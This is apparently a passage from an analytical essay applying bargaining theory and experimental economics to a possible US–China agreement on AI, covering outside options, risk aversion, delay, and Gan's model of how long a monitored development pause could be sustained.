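Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared two predictions about how outside options affect bargaining. The conventional one treats them as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Under the other, known as "deal-me-out", they change the split only if a bargainer would do better by leaving. If a leader and a follower are dividing 100 and could get 40 and 10 elsewhere, the conventional rule predicts a 65–35 split and deal-me-out predicts 50–50. Subjects received their outside options at random and could leave only when responding to an offer. Deal-me-out performed well compared with the conventional prediction.

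Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, repeated the test with more extreme outside options, which some subjects had to earn. Pairs of students in Oslo took turns proposing how to split 80 units, and each student had an outside option worth 20 or 60. The 80 units and the outside options all shrank by 10% after each round. A student who received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or leave with their outside option, in which case the other student got nothing. Some subjects were assigned their options at random, while others competed for them in a ten-minute decoding task, in which the better half earned 60 and the rest 20.

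| Responder's option / proposer's option | Responder's share in theory | Average share, random options | Average share, earned options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | 47.4% | 47.9% | 46.9% |
| 20 / 60 | 25% | 51.5% | 41.6% |
| 60 / 20 | 75% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| 60 / 60 | 75% | 74.5% | 71.3% |

Earning an option made no statistically significant difference to the responder's share. Responders with an option of 60 got close to the predicted 75%, but a proposer's option of 60 had much less effect than predicted. A proposer with that option should have offered a responder with 20 only a quarter of the total, but the actual averages were far higher. Part of the gap may come from how the averages treat rejected offers. They count the share of whoever was responding when the game ended, which could be the original proposer if the first responder refused a poor offer.

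These results are weaker evidence for deal-me-out over Nash's formula than they first appear. Options of 20 and 60 add up to the entire 80, so both rules predict a 25–75 split. When both options are 20, Nash's formula gives the responder 50%, which is close to the 47.4% in the alternating-offers game. Responders also took the outside option in 26% of games with random options and 41% of games with earned ones, although in theory every pair should have agreed.

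Deal-me-out also did well in less structured bargaining. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and could send messages and proposals freely. The 12 bargaining situations differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily the eggs were taxed and how many hens each person got without a deal. In one, all hens were equally productive, the eggs were untaxed, and the no-deal payoffs were 90 and 30 hens. Nash's solution gives 105–45, deal-me-out gives 90–60, and an equal division gives 75–75.

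Of the six rules Navarro and Veszteg tested, deal-me-out was on average the closest to the agreements across all the situations, and the Nash solution performed poorly. But the most common agreement was an equal split of the money. Equal splits were much less common when one person would have earned more without a deal, though some people still accepted them.

The good fit does not show that the subjects reasoned as Rubinstein's bargainers do. They received the no-deal hens if time ran out, and the strategic theory gives no reason to ignore payoffs of that kind. Navarro and Veszteg deliberately treated these disagreement payoffs and outside options as the same thing. The subjects may simply have favoured an equal split unless it would cost one of them money. This would fit Anbarci and Feltovich's finding that agreements respond more strongly to a no-deal payoff once it exceeds half the total.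 If they did favour an equal split, these results may be a poor guide to bargaining over AI, where the gains have no obvious midpoint.

### Paying for a better outside option

Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, tested whether people would pay to improve their bargaining position. In the first experiment, 202 students in New Zealand played in pairs, one as seller and one as buyer. The seller started with 10 tokens and could spend them on an outside option. The buyer then made a single offer to divide 100 tokens. If the seller refused, the buyer got nothing and the seller got the outside option, or nothing if they had not bought one. Each buyer stated in advance what they would offer if the seller bought the option and what they would offer if the seller did not.

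| Value of the option | Sellers who bought it | Average offer if bought | Average offer if not bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| 35 | 57% | 43.9 | 38.1 |
| 65 | 84% | 56.2 | 45.1 |

If both players cared only about their own money, the buyer would offer nothing to a seller without an option and exactly the option's value to a seller with one, so every seller should invest in an option. But buyers offered substantial amounts even to sellers without an option, so an option of 25 raised the average offer by less than 2 tokens and an option of 35 by about 6. Neither increase covered the cost of 10, although the options also protected sellers against very low offers. The option of 65 was clearly worth buying, because a seller could take the 65 if the offer was lower. A third of the sellers who bought it refused their offers, and these pairs lost the gains from a deal.

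The outside option principle does not explain this pattern, although it resembles it, because with only one offer and no chance to reply, even a small option should improve the seller's terms. Morita and Servátka attribute the difference mainly to buyers' concern for sellers.

In a second experiment, in Sydney, sellers could buy an option of 25, 35 or 65 for the same 10 tokens, and nearly all who bought one chose 65. Buyers offered these sellers an average of 58.1 tokens, compared with 64.8 when a computer assigned the option of 65 at random. They also offered more to a seller who had chosen not to invest (34.0) than to one for whom the computer had made that choice (26.3). A visible attempt to gain bargaining power can therefore reduce a rival's goodwill. Rival governments may have less goodwill to lose than students, and an AI programme that also has civilian uses may not look like such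 an attempt.

### Where the principle fails

The principle depends on when a party can leave. In the game above, a party has to hear and refuse its rival's offer before leaving, so the rival always has a last chance to keep it in the talks. Binmore and colleagues describe a version by Shaked in which a party can leave immediately after its own offer is refused, as it might in a fast market where people make binding deals by telephone. A party can then present an offer as final. The rival believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the theory no longer predicts a single division. Harsanyi and Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options, though their model is not strictly comparable. Binmore and colleagues found this worrying and called for more research.

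Commitment can make even a weak option valuable. Suppose the leader can commit to leaving for an option worth 40 unless it gets 80. The follower would accept 20, because it would get only 10 elsewhere. Nash's theory of threats assumes that parties can make such commitments, while the outside option principle assumes that they cannot.

The prediction of a single division also fails when more than two parties must agree. In Shaked's example, three players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed amount. If a round of delay reduces the value by no more than half, any division can be an equilibrium. This matters for a coalition whose members must approve the deal themselves, since they are then parties to the talks and not just an alternative to them.

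Finally, the follower may not know how good the leader's alternative is. Suppose the follower can make one final offer, and the leader's outside option is worth either 40 or 60. If the follower offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when the leader's option is worth 40, but when the option is worth 60, the leader leaves and the follower gets 10. The follower therefore does better to offer 60 if it thinks the chance that the option is worth 60 is above 40%. A leader whose option is worth only 40 would then also get 60, so it has reason to hide how far its AI programme has progressed.

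## Why the more cautious party gets less

The half-the-difference formula assumes that a party values a gamble at its average payoff. A risk-averse party values it at less than that, so it prefers 50 units for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns each payoff a number such that the party chooses the option with the highest average utility. A party is risk-averse if the function is concave, meaning each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

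For example, a party with utility √x gets a utility of 10 from 100 units and 0 from nothing, so an even chance of either gives it an average utility of 5. A certain 25 units would also give it 5, so it would accept 25 in place of the gamble. Below, the "cautious" party has this utility function and its rival is risk-neutral.

### Why caution weakens a bargainer

In 1981 Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that a bargainer does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. The theorem holds for both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Rausser and Simon restate it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016).

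Suppose the two parties divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule multiplies gains in utility, so if the cautious party receives x, the solution maximises

√x × (100 − x).

If x is the cautious party's share, the Nash product √x(100 − x) is greatest where (100 − x)/(2√x) = √x, which means 100 − x = 2x. The cautious party therefore gets 33.3 and its rival 66.7. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the cautious party gets 38.2.

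An even split fails because the two parties would take different risks to improve on it. To get 51 units instead of 50, the risk-neutral party would accept up to a 2% chance that the talks collapse, but the cautious party would accept only about 1%. The risk-neutral party can therefore hold out longer. When the cautious party gets 33.3 and the risk-neutral party gets 66.7, each would accept a risk of about 1.5% for one more unit, so neither has an advantage.

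The general proof uses the same comparison. Nash's solution divides the gains so that one more unit would raise each party's utility by the same percentage, u′/u, where u is the utility gained over no deal. A more cautious party in the same position has utility φ(u), where φ is concave and φ(0) = 0. A concave function that starts at zero is flatter at any point than its average slope up to that point, so φ′(u) is less than φ(u)/u. The cautious party's percentage gain, φ′(u)u′/φ(u), is therefore smaller than u′/u, and moving some of its share to its opponent raises the product of their utilities.

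Rausser and Simon add that, under Nash's rule, a party loses by being averse to gambles that include bad outcomes, especially a breakdown of the talks, but not by being averse to gambles among good outcomes. Imagine a state that is risk-neutral over amounts up to 40 units but puts no value on anything more. It would never risk 40 units to get 90, while the square-root party would if the odds were good enough. Yet against a risk-neutral rival it gets 40, compared with 33.3 for the square-root party, because it is less averse to gambles that could leave it with little.

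Caution reduces a party's share by less when no-deal payoffs are secure. Suppose that without a deal the leader is certain to get 20 and the follower 10. A cautious follower's share y then maximises (√y − √10) × (80 − y), so it gets 40 instead of the 45 it would get if neither party were cautious. If only the leader is cautious, it gets 51.4 instead of 55.

### When no deal means a race

An AI race offers no such security. Suppose that without a deal each side has an even chance of winning 80 units and otherwise gets nothing. The risk-neutral party values this at 40. The cautious party's average utility is √80/2, or 4.47, which is also the utility of a certain 20. The bargain therefore maximises

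(√x − √20) × (100 − x − 40).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

60 − 3x + 2√20 × √x = 0,

and the solution is √x = 6.20, or x = 38.5. Two risk-neutral parties would get 50 each.

Of the 11.5 units that the cautious party loses, 10 come from the lower value it puts on the race. Putting 20 and 40 into the half-the-difference formula would alone reduce its share to 40. The remaining 1.5 come from its caution about the talks themselves.

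| What each side gets without a deal | Share if both are risk-neutral | Cautious party's share against a risk-neutral rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 33.3 |
| A certain 40 | 50 | 49.7 |
| An even chance of 80 or nothing | 50 | 38.5 |
| The same race, with a 30% chance of total loss | 50 | 36.6 |

Suppose the parties' alternative to a deal is either a certain 40 or an even chance of 80 or nothing. Both average 40, but the cautious party gets 11 fewer units in the deal when the alternative is the gamble. A risk of catastrophe slightly widens the gap between the parties, even though both face the same danger and agree on its probability.

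### When the agreement is the bigger gamble

The theorem assumes that the parties divide something certain. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) allowed agreements to have uncertain outcomes and found that caution can then be an advantage. If signing could leave a party worse off than refusing, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will sign.

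Take two states that would each get a certain 20 without a deal. Under a treaty that is sure to last, the cautious state gets 47.1 of the 100. Now suppose the treaty has a 20% chance of breaking down and leaving both with nothing. A risk-neutral state would sign for any share above 25, but the cautious one would refuse anything below 31.25. The solution maximises

(0.8√x − √20) × (0.8 × (100 − x) − 20),

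and the cautious state gets 51.8, more than half. In this example caution pays once the chance of a breakdown exceeds about 13.5%.

A state might well break a treaty on AI, since no court can enforce it and the state may be able to train a model in secret. This risk alone does not make caution an advantage. If a breach only returned both states to the race they would have run anyway, that risk would reduce both states' gains from signing by the same proportion, and the cautious state would still get 38.5.

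The danger is greater if a state slows down under the treaty while its rival cheats. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival breaks the treaty and takes 80, leaving the complying state with nothing. Without a treaty, each state would have an even chance of getting the 80. A risk-neutral complying state would get 60 to compensate for the risk of cheating, but a cautious one would get only 49.6 because it still fears the race more than the treaty.

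Roth and Rothblum worked out when caution helps or hurts a bargainer if the no-deal outcome is certain. Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, took up the harder case of a risky disagreement point, which is closer to an AI race. An AI settlement would resemble the exception, in which caution helps, if failed talks left today's controls in place and the treaty exposed a state to betrayal. If failed talks meant an unrestrained race, the more cautious party would probably get less, as it ordinarily does.

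The way a settlement shares risk also matters. One state might accept a fixed annual payment while the other keeps the uncertain remainder of the revenue from AI. White, in *Prudence in Bargaining*, finds that a risk-averse party typically receives more when its payoff from the agreement becomes risky, because the risk makes it bargain more patiently. Some cautious parties can even end up better off with a risky payoff than a certain one. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, tested a similar arrangement in the laboratory. The players who bore the risk received a premium, but disagreements became more common as the risk grew.

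### Fear of a risk and belief in it

A state may dread a race because it dislikes risk or because it thinks the race will go badly. A risk-neutral state that puts its chance of winning the 80 at only 25% values the race at 20, just as the cautious state does at even odds. It would get 40 in the deal, while the cautious state would get 38.5, so a rival could hardly tell from their demands which state was which.

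The difference matters because evidence can change an estimate. Suppose the leader and follower from the earlier example are both risk-neutral, with no-deal payoffs of 20 and 10, and the leader comes to believe that a race has a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would leave each side with a payoff of −100. The leader now values having no deal at −16. If the follower sees no such danger and still expects 10, and each knows how the other values a race, the leader's share falls from 55 to 37. If the leader can persuade the follower of the danger, the follower's no-deal value drops to −23 and the leader gets 53.5.

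A state that fears catastrophe more may therefore concede a great deal, but mainly when its rival has little fear of it. That gives the state a strong bargaining reason to share its safety research, which might persuade the rival that the risk is serious. Sharing would help less if the two states already agreed on the odds of catastrophe and one was less willing to accept them.

### Pretending to be reckless

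If caution reduces a state's share, the state may try to hide it. In the race for 80, the cautious state gets 38.5 if its rival knows its preferences and 50 if the rival thinks it is risk-neutral. But the bluff could fail if the rival insists on 61.5 and the talks collapse into a race. Under the cautious state's utility function, bluffing is still worthwhile if it adds less than a one-in-three chance of collapse. Rausser and Simon's result suggests that the state would have to fake indifference to a breakdown. A reputation for risking money or territory it could easily do without would not help much.

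A related experiment, though not about risk aversion, suggests that this kind of hard bargaining may gain little on average. *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth 1986) describes a game in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets, one playing for a prize of $20 and the other for $5. Players with the smaller prize demanded more tickets when they knew about the larger one. When it was unclear who knew what, more failed talks offset the better terms these players won, so they earned no more overall. Disagreement peaked at 33% when only the $5 player knew both prizes but didn't know that the other was uninformed. That player could not tell whether the other's doubts about the $5 prize were honest or a ploy. Rival states would have the same trouble judging each other's willingness to take risks.

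A party may even benefit from seeming more cautious than it is. Osborne reached this conclusion in a model of a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in without knowing exactly what kind of opponent it faces. A simple case suggests how this can happen. Suppose each side demands 60 and could settle for 40 by conceding, while a collapse would leave it with nothing. A risk-neutral party will keep waiting if its rival is twice as likely to concede as the talks are to collapse, since it would gain 20 from a concession and lose 40 from a collapse. A more cautious party, whose utility is the square root of what it receives, needs the rival to be about 4.5 times as likely to concede. In an equilibrium where both sides are just willing to wait, a rival that believes it faces the cautious party must concede at that faster rate, so a risk-neutral party gains from being mistaken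 for a cautious one.

In Abreu and Pearce's model of reputation, the same faster rate works against the party that seems cautious. If its rival refuses to concede, the refusal soon becomes convincing evidence of stubbornness, so the cautious-looking party has to give in first. The theory therefore doesn't imply that looking reckless is generally a good strategy, and a state would need to know a lot about its opponent before choosing whether to feign caution or recklessness.

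### Whether caution encourages racing

Caution can make a state spend more on AI capability or less, depending on what the money buys. Some spending works like insurance. For example, a domestic chip supply or stronger cyber defence may guarantee a state a tolerable outcome if talks fail. If the follower raises its certain no-deal payoff from 10 to 20, its share of the deal rises by 5 when it is risk-neutral, from 45 to 50, and by 7.1 when it is cautious, from 40 to 47.1. The cautious follower gains more because it was conceding more when its no-deal payoff was lower.

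Other spending only improves a state's odds in a contest, and the state loses the money whether it wins or not. Suppose a state has 20 units of its own and expects to fight for a prize of 80 at even odds. A risk-neutral state would pay up to 8 to raise its chance of winning to 60%. A state with square-root utility would pay only about 6.9, because the expense hurts most if it loses. If the cautious state expected to settle with a risk-neutral rival instead, it would pay about 7.4, since better odds would get it a larger guaranteed share.

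On these figures, caution increases the incentive to build a secure fallback by about 40% and reduces the incentive to bid for victory by 8% to 14%. The percentages depend on the square-root function, but the direction is plausible for AI. A cautious government would favour defences and reliable supplies over an all-out attempt to reach a decisive system first. The two strategies are hard to separate, because the same chips and researchers serve both. A government may also see the race as insurance, if it thinks losing would be the catastrophe or that its own system would be safer than its rival's, as in Tan's "saviour premium".

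### How large the effect is in experiments

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, tested the ordinary prediction and the exception in three studies. They measured people's caution with choices such as $5 for sure or a gamble between $16 and $4, then paired more cautious people with less cautious ones to bargain over lottery tickets. If a pair agreed, each player's tickets determined their chance of winning a large prize instead of a small one. Players who failed to agree received a separate fixed amount.

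In one game this fixed amount was higher than the small prize, so an agreement could turn out worse than none, and in the other it was lower. Nash's theory predicts that the more cautious player will get better terms in the first game than in the second, and the results supported this only modestly. As Roth explains, the effect was smaller than some of those produced by "focal points", divisions that stand out as obvious or fair. In the earlier game with prizes of $20 and $5, for example, agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets and around a 20–80 split that gave both players the same expected winnings. Standard theory predicts only the equal split of tickets. The prizes were small, however, and people may be more cautious when the stakes are high.

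Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* measured caution and beliefs separately. In the experiment, 63 buyer-seller pairs bargained for 15 rounds over about $2 a round. In ten of the rounds, if a pair failed to agree, a computer divided the money by a random draw that favoured neither side on average. Before each of these rounds, the subjects predicted what they would get from it.

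More risk-averse sellers ended with final positions about 10 cents lower, or 5% of the $2. Risk aversion had no statistically significant effect on buyers' final positions or on whether pairs agreed. Optimism mattered more. When the random draw varied widely, the average buyer and the average seller expected results 35 cents apart, each in their own favour. This gap was twice as large as when the draw varied little. The more optimistic a pair was, the more often it failed to agree.

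The common argument that an uncertain alternative pushes cautious parties to settle may therefore not always hold. Pairs failed to agree in 61% of rounds with the widely varying draw and 58% with the narrower one, compared with 18% when both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. Part of that difference arose because a random draw still divided the whole $2, so pairs lost less by failing to agree. Once Dickinson controlled for beliefs and risk preferences, disagreement rates under the two kinds of draw no longer differed significantly. An unpredictable AI race might frighten both governments, but it also makes it easier for each to believe that it would win.

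*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* also links failed talks to beliefs. Taking an easy quiz tends to make people overrate their performance. Subjects who had taken one failed to agree 15% of the time, compared with 4% after a hard quiz. When the easy-quiz subjects had little to gain from agreeing, the failure rate was 28%.

### What governments' statements reveal

None of these experiments can measure how cautious the United States or China is, and the two governments' public statements are weak evidence of it. On one day in November 2026, for example, Trump spoke both of winning the race and of joint guardrails. The theory doesn't show how to correct such statements for bargaining tactics, because a state may gain from sounding either braver or more frightened than it is.

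A warning about catastrophe also doesn't distinguish between the two things that Dickinson measured separately, since it may express a high estimate of the danger, a strong dislike of risk, or both. Sacrifices are better evidence than words. A government that delayed a valuable system while its rival pressed ahead would show that it took the danger seriously, but outsiders would still need to know how likely it thought a catastrophe was before they could call it cautious.

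## Whether the leader gains by delaying an agreement

A government may also put off an agreement because it expects better terms later. Today, no-deal payoffs of 20 and 10 give the leader 55 of the 100 units. If the leader's progress in AI raises its no-deal payoff to 40 in a year, while the follower's stays at 10, the half-the-difference formula will then give the leader 65.

Delay makes an agreement worth less because both sides go without the gains in the meantime. If a year's delay reduces all value by 10%, next year's 65 is worth 58.5 today, so the leader refuses 55. If the reduction is more than 15.4%, the leader does better to accept 55 now. Even at 10%, the leader gains by waiting only if its no-deal payoff rises from 20 to more than 32 within the year.

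### Why growing strength alone does not explain delay

The follower would get 35 next year, which is worth 31.5 today. The two sides would share a total worth 90 today if they waited, compared with 100 if they signed now. Any deal today that gives the leader between 58.5 and 68.5 is therefore better for both than waiting.

If the talks fail today, the two sides will settle next year, so the disagreement point today is 58.5 for the leader and 31.5 for the follower. The surplus from agreeing today is the 10 units that delay would destroy. If the two sides divide it equally, the leader gets 63.5 and the follower 36.5. A follower that offers only 55 is wrongly assuming that failure today would rule out any later deal.

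| Cost of a year's delay | Value of waiting to the leader | Value of waiting to the follower | Equal division of the surplus today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63.7 | 34.3 | 64.7–35.3 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 31.5 | 63.5–36.5 |
| 30% | 45.5 | 24.5 | 60.5–39.5 |

The leader thus gets most of the benefit of next year's strength without waiting for it. Even if a year's delay would reduce the gains by 30%, making waiting worth less than 55 to the leader, it can still expect 60.5 from an agreement now, because delay would hurt the follower too.

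A leader that expects to grow stronger has good reason to ask for more now, but it needs another reason to delay signing. The political scientist Fearon (1995) names two causes of failed bargains between states: they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to a deal that both prefer.

### When the leader can reopen the terms

No court can hold the leader to an agreement that gives it 63.5 units. Suppose 10 of the 100 units come in the first year and the other 90, at today's value, come later. Once its no-deal payoff has reached 40, the leader can threaten to withdraw unless it gets 65% of what remains. It then gets 58.5 of the later gains and the follower gets 31.5, the same amounts as if they had waited.

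They would still have the first year's 10 units to divide, however, and an equal division would again bring them to 63.5 and 36.5. The leader's inability to promise restraint does not block this deal, and it even weakens the leader's reason to wait, since the leader can sign now and renegotiate when it is stronger.

The follower may refuse to sign an agreement that weakens it if the leader can later reopen the terms. Suppose the agreement requires the follower to close its own chip programme, so that a breakdown a year later would leave it with −20 instead of 10. The leader could then reopen the terms and take 80, leaving the follower 20, which is worth 18 today. Even if the follower kept all 10 units from the first year, its total would be 28, less than the 31.5 it gets by waiting, so it would not sign.

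Making concessions in smaller steps can help the two sides reach an agreement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) discusses a model by Fearon in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes its opponent stronger in the next round. As long as small concessions shift the military balance only slightly, the two states never fight. A sudden jump can lead to war, but Powell finds that if war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, it is certain only when one side's chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a follower might agree to wind down a chip programme in stages even if it would refuse to close it all at once.

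### Limits on payment and knowledge

To stop the leader from waiting, the follower has to give it at least 58.5 units, which is 3.5 more than the leader would get under today's no-deal payoffs. The follower may not be able to give that much, because security is hard to transfer. If it can add only 2 units, the leader is offered 57 and prefers to wait.

Some prizes cannot be divided. Powell treats this as another commitment problem, because there are still agreements that both states prefer to fighting. They could draw lots for the prize, for example, but the loser would have little reason to respect the result.

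The two sides may also disagree about how fast the lead is growing. The leader expects 65 next year and so requires 58.5 today. If the follower expects their positions to stay the same, it counts on 45 next year and requires 40.5 today. Together they require 99, which leaves 1 unit of surplus. If the follower instead expects to gain a little ground and get 47.5, it requires 42.75 today. The total is then 101.25, so no deal today can satisfy both.

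The less value the sides lose by waiting, the smaller the disagreement about the trend that can prevent a deal. If a year's delay reduces the value of the gains by 10%, the sides can agree today only if the shares they expect next year add up to less than about 111%. If it reduces the value by 2%, the limit is 102%.

Better information does not always make agreement more likely. Powell points out that Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them.

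### Why a long future makes states hold out

An agreement that will last for decades is easier to enforce in one respect, because a state that cheats risks losing many years of cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that such an agreement can also be harder to reach.

His model is a war of attrition over two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, and both suffer losses until one gives in. They then start cooperating, although either can cheat and benefit until the other notices. If neither expects a deal to last despite this temptation, they have no reason to bargain seriously.

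When both deals are enforceable, patient states hold out longer. Better terms will benefit them for many years, and another month without a deal costs them little. Let x be the first state's share under the deal it prefers and y its share under the other deal, with the full yearly value of cooperation set at 1. The yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, and r is the yearly discount rate. Unless one state gives in at once, the expected delay is

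(x − y)/(r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y))).

Suppose the leader insists on 65% of the gains, the follower insists on giving it only 55%, and neither gets anything until they agree. The expected delay is 1.1 years at a discount rate of 10% and 5.6 years at 2%.

Uncertainty can make the standoff much longer. In another version of the model, the winner gets the whole prize, and neither state knows how much the other is losing without a deal. The state that is losing less holds out longer and gets the prize. The expected delay is about 1/r, where r is the discount rate, or roughly ten years at a rate of 10%.

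These delays depend heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can propose any division and know each other's payoffs, most models predict immediate agreement, as Rubinstein's alternating-offers model does. If they can propose any division but have private information, Fearon concludes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer.

Fearon finds some support for the model in the Cold War. In a memo of June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". The two countries did not conclude their first strategic arms limitation treaty until 1972. The difficulty of verification also contributed to the delay, since the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections and satellites could not verify compliance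 until the 1960s. Fearon thinks the dispute over terms was the larger obstacle, but the two causes are hard to separate.

A firm deadline can shorten a standoff. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let similar deadlines pass. The US and Chinese governments have already extended their trade truce, so neither has much reason to treat the next expiry date as final.

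### The follower may hurry, stall or attack

A follower that expects the gap to widen should try to sign early. It would give up as much as 13.5 units to sign now, because a 55–45 deal today is worth that much more to it than next year's deal.

A follower that expects to catch up may gain by stalling. Suppose its no-deal payoff will rise from 10 to 20 in a year while the leader's stays at 20. Next year's deal will then be 50–50. If a year's delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, the follower's 50 is worth 45 today, the same as it can get now. It gains by stalling if it expects to advance any faster or if delay reduces the value by any less.

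The third possibility is that the follower attacks the leader, or sabotages its AI programme, before the gap widens. Powell explains why a leader may be unable to prevent this by offering better terms. It can give the follower all of this year's gains, but it can't credibly promise to accept less next year than it could then take without a deal. An attack becomes attractive when

discounted future no-deal payoff of the leader − its current no-deal payoff > current surplus.

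In the two-date example, the left side is 0.9 × 40 − 20 = 16, which is less than the surplus of 70, so the expected shift in power is too small to cause a war. The leader can credibly offer the follower up to 64, far more than the 10 it would get without a deal.

The result changes if the leader is about to complete a decisive system and the follower can still stop it. Suppose the system would give the leader 90 units without a deal, and the follower could secure 40 by attacking now. The leader can offer only the first year's 10 units plus the 10 units it could not take for itself later, which are worth 9 today. The total of 19 is less than 40, so the follower attacks.

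War is also less likely when it would destroy more. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, patient states fight when the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no increase is large enough to make them fight. Tingley finds that a declining party is more attracted to conflict when it values the future more. The same is true of the lasting rivals in Skaperdas's model.

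Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that economic shifts this large and rapid are "exceedingly rare". Whether AI could produce one depends on whether anyone can build a decisive system, which nobody yet knows. But even a small risk of attack matters to a leader deciding whether to wait, because it gains only 3.5 units more by waiting than by accepting a deal at 55. If an attack would leave the leader with 5, as in the earlier sabotage example, a 7% chance of attack during the year would wipe out that gain.

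### Gan's model of a pause that becomes harder to keep

So far the total value of a deal has stayed at 100 however long the parties wait, but an agreement to pause AI development might lose value over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader six months ahead of a follower. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered (diffusion). Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress but slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

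The two countries consider a 36-month pause in which neither makes its AI more capable, though both continue safety research. Either could break the pause in secret. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its programme and the two race. The response window is the time inspectors have to discover the cheating. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the leader, minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme.

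Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats and isn't discovered within the window gets 3.2, and the country it deceives gets 0.6. Cheating is therefore unattractive if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of discovering it in time, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This is a low standard of security, since at that threshold a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three.

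Inspection costs more when the window is shorter because inspectors have to work faster. With Gan's assumed costs, each country has to pay about 10.3 divided by the length of the window in months. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains by pausing instead of racing, so the window has to last at least 6.9 months.

In the model, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

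| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost per country | Payoff after monitoring (a race pays 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.9 months, and each country would lose more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it would gain from the pause. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a five-year pause.

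| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting a programme takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
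| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Month 31.8 is the limit of the model, because a country that cheated any later could not catch up before the pause was due to end. Matched safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. The pause is then worth more to both countries, so they will pay more for monitoring and have less reason to cheat. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, but the pause still lasts longer than in the original example if this raises monitoring costs by less than 27%.

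A leader that delays an agreement to grow stronger could make a later pause either easier or harder to sustain. In the row on control of a race, if the leader's expected share of control rises from 50% to 55%, the follower gains less from the pause and more from cheating, so the pause fails eight months earlier. At 60%, the pause can last only until month 2.9. A longer capability lead has the opposite effect because it gives the leader more time to respond.

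Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The months in which governments could sustain a pause also depend on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. In the scenario behind the model, the risk is much higher, and a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If governments used that risk, they could sustain a pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart.

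Gan also assumes that a follower wins a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In the model's simulation, the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The model leaves out renegotiation, any effect of the pause on investment in chips, and false alarms, which might make cooperation harder. Repeated renewal might make cooperation easier.

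### What growing computing power does to the value of waiting

By Gan's figures, if the two countries informally stopped advancing and then spent a year negotiating a formal agreement, the response window would have shrunk to 8.6 months by the time they signed. They could sustain the formal pause for only about seven more months, compared with nearly 19 if they had signed at the start.

Delay then reduces the total to be divided as well as postponing it. In the earlier example, the leader's no-deal payoff will rise from 20 to 40. If the leader values a payoff a year away 10% less than the same payoff today, it does better by accepting 55 now if a year's delay would also cut the deal's total value from 100 to less than about 92.

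If the countries keep racing while they negotiate, these dates don't apply, because the capability gap changes along with computing power. The leader could gain time to respond if its lead grew quickly enough. But growth in computing power alone can't justify delaying a pause agreement, since it makes cheating faster for both sides.

### Whether the American lead is growing

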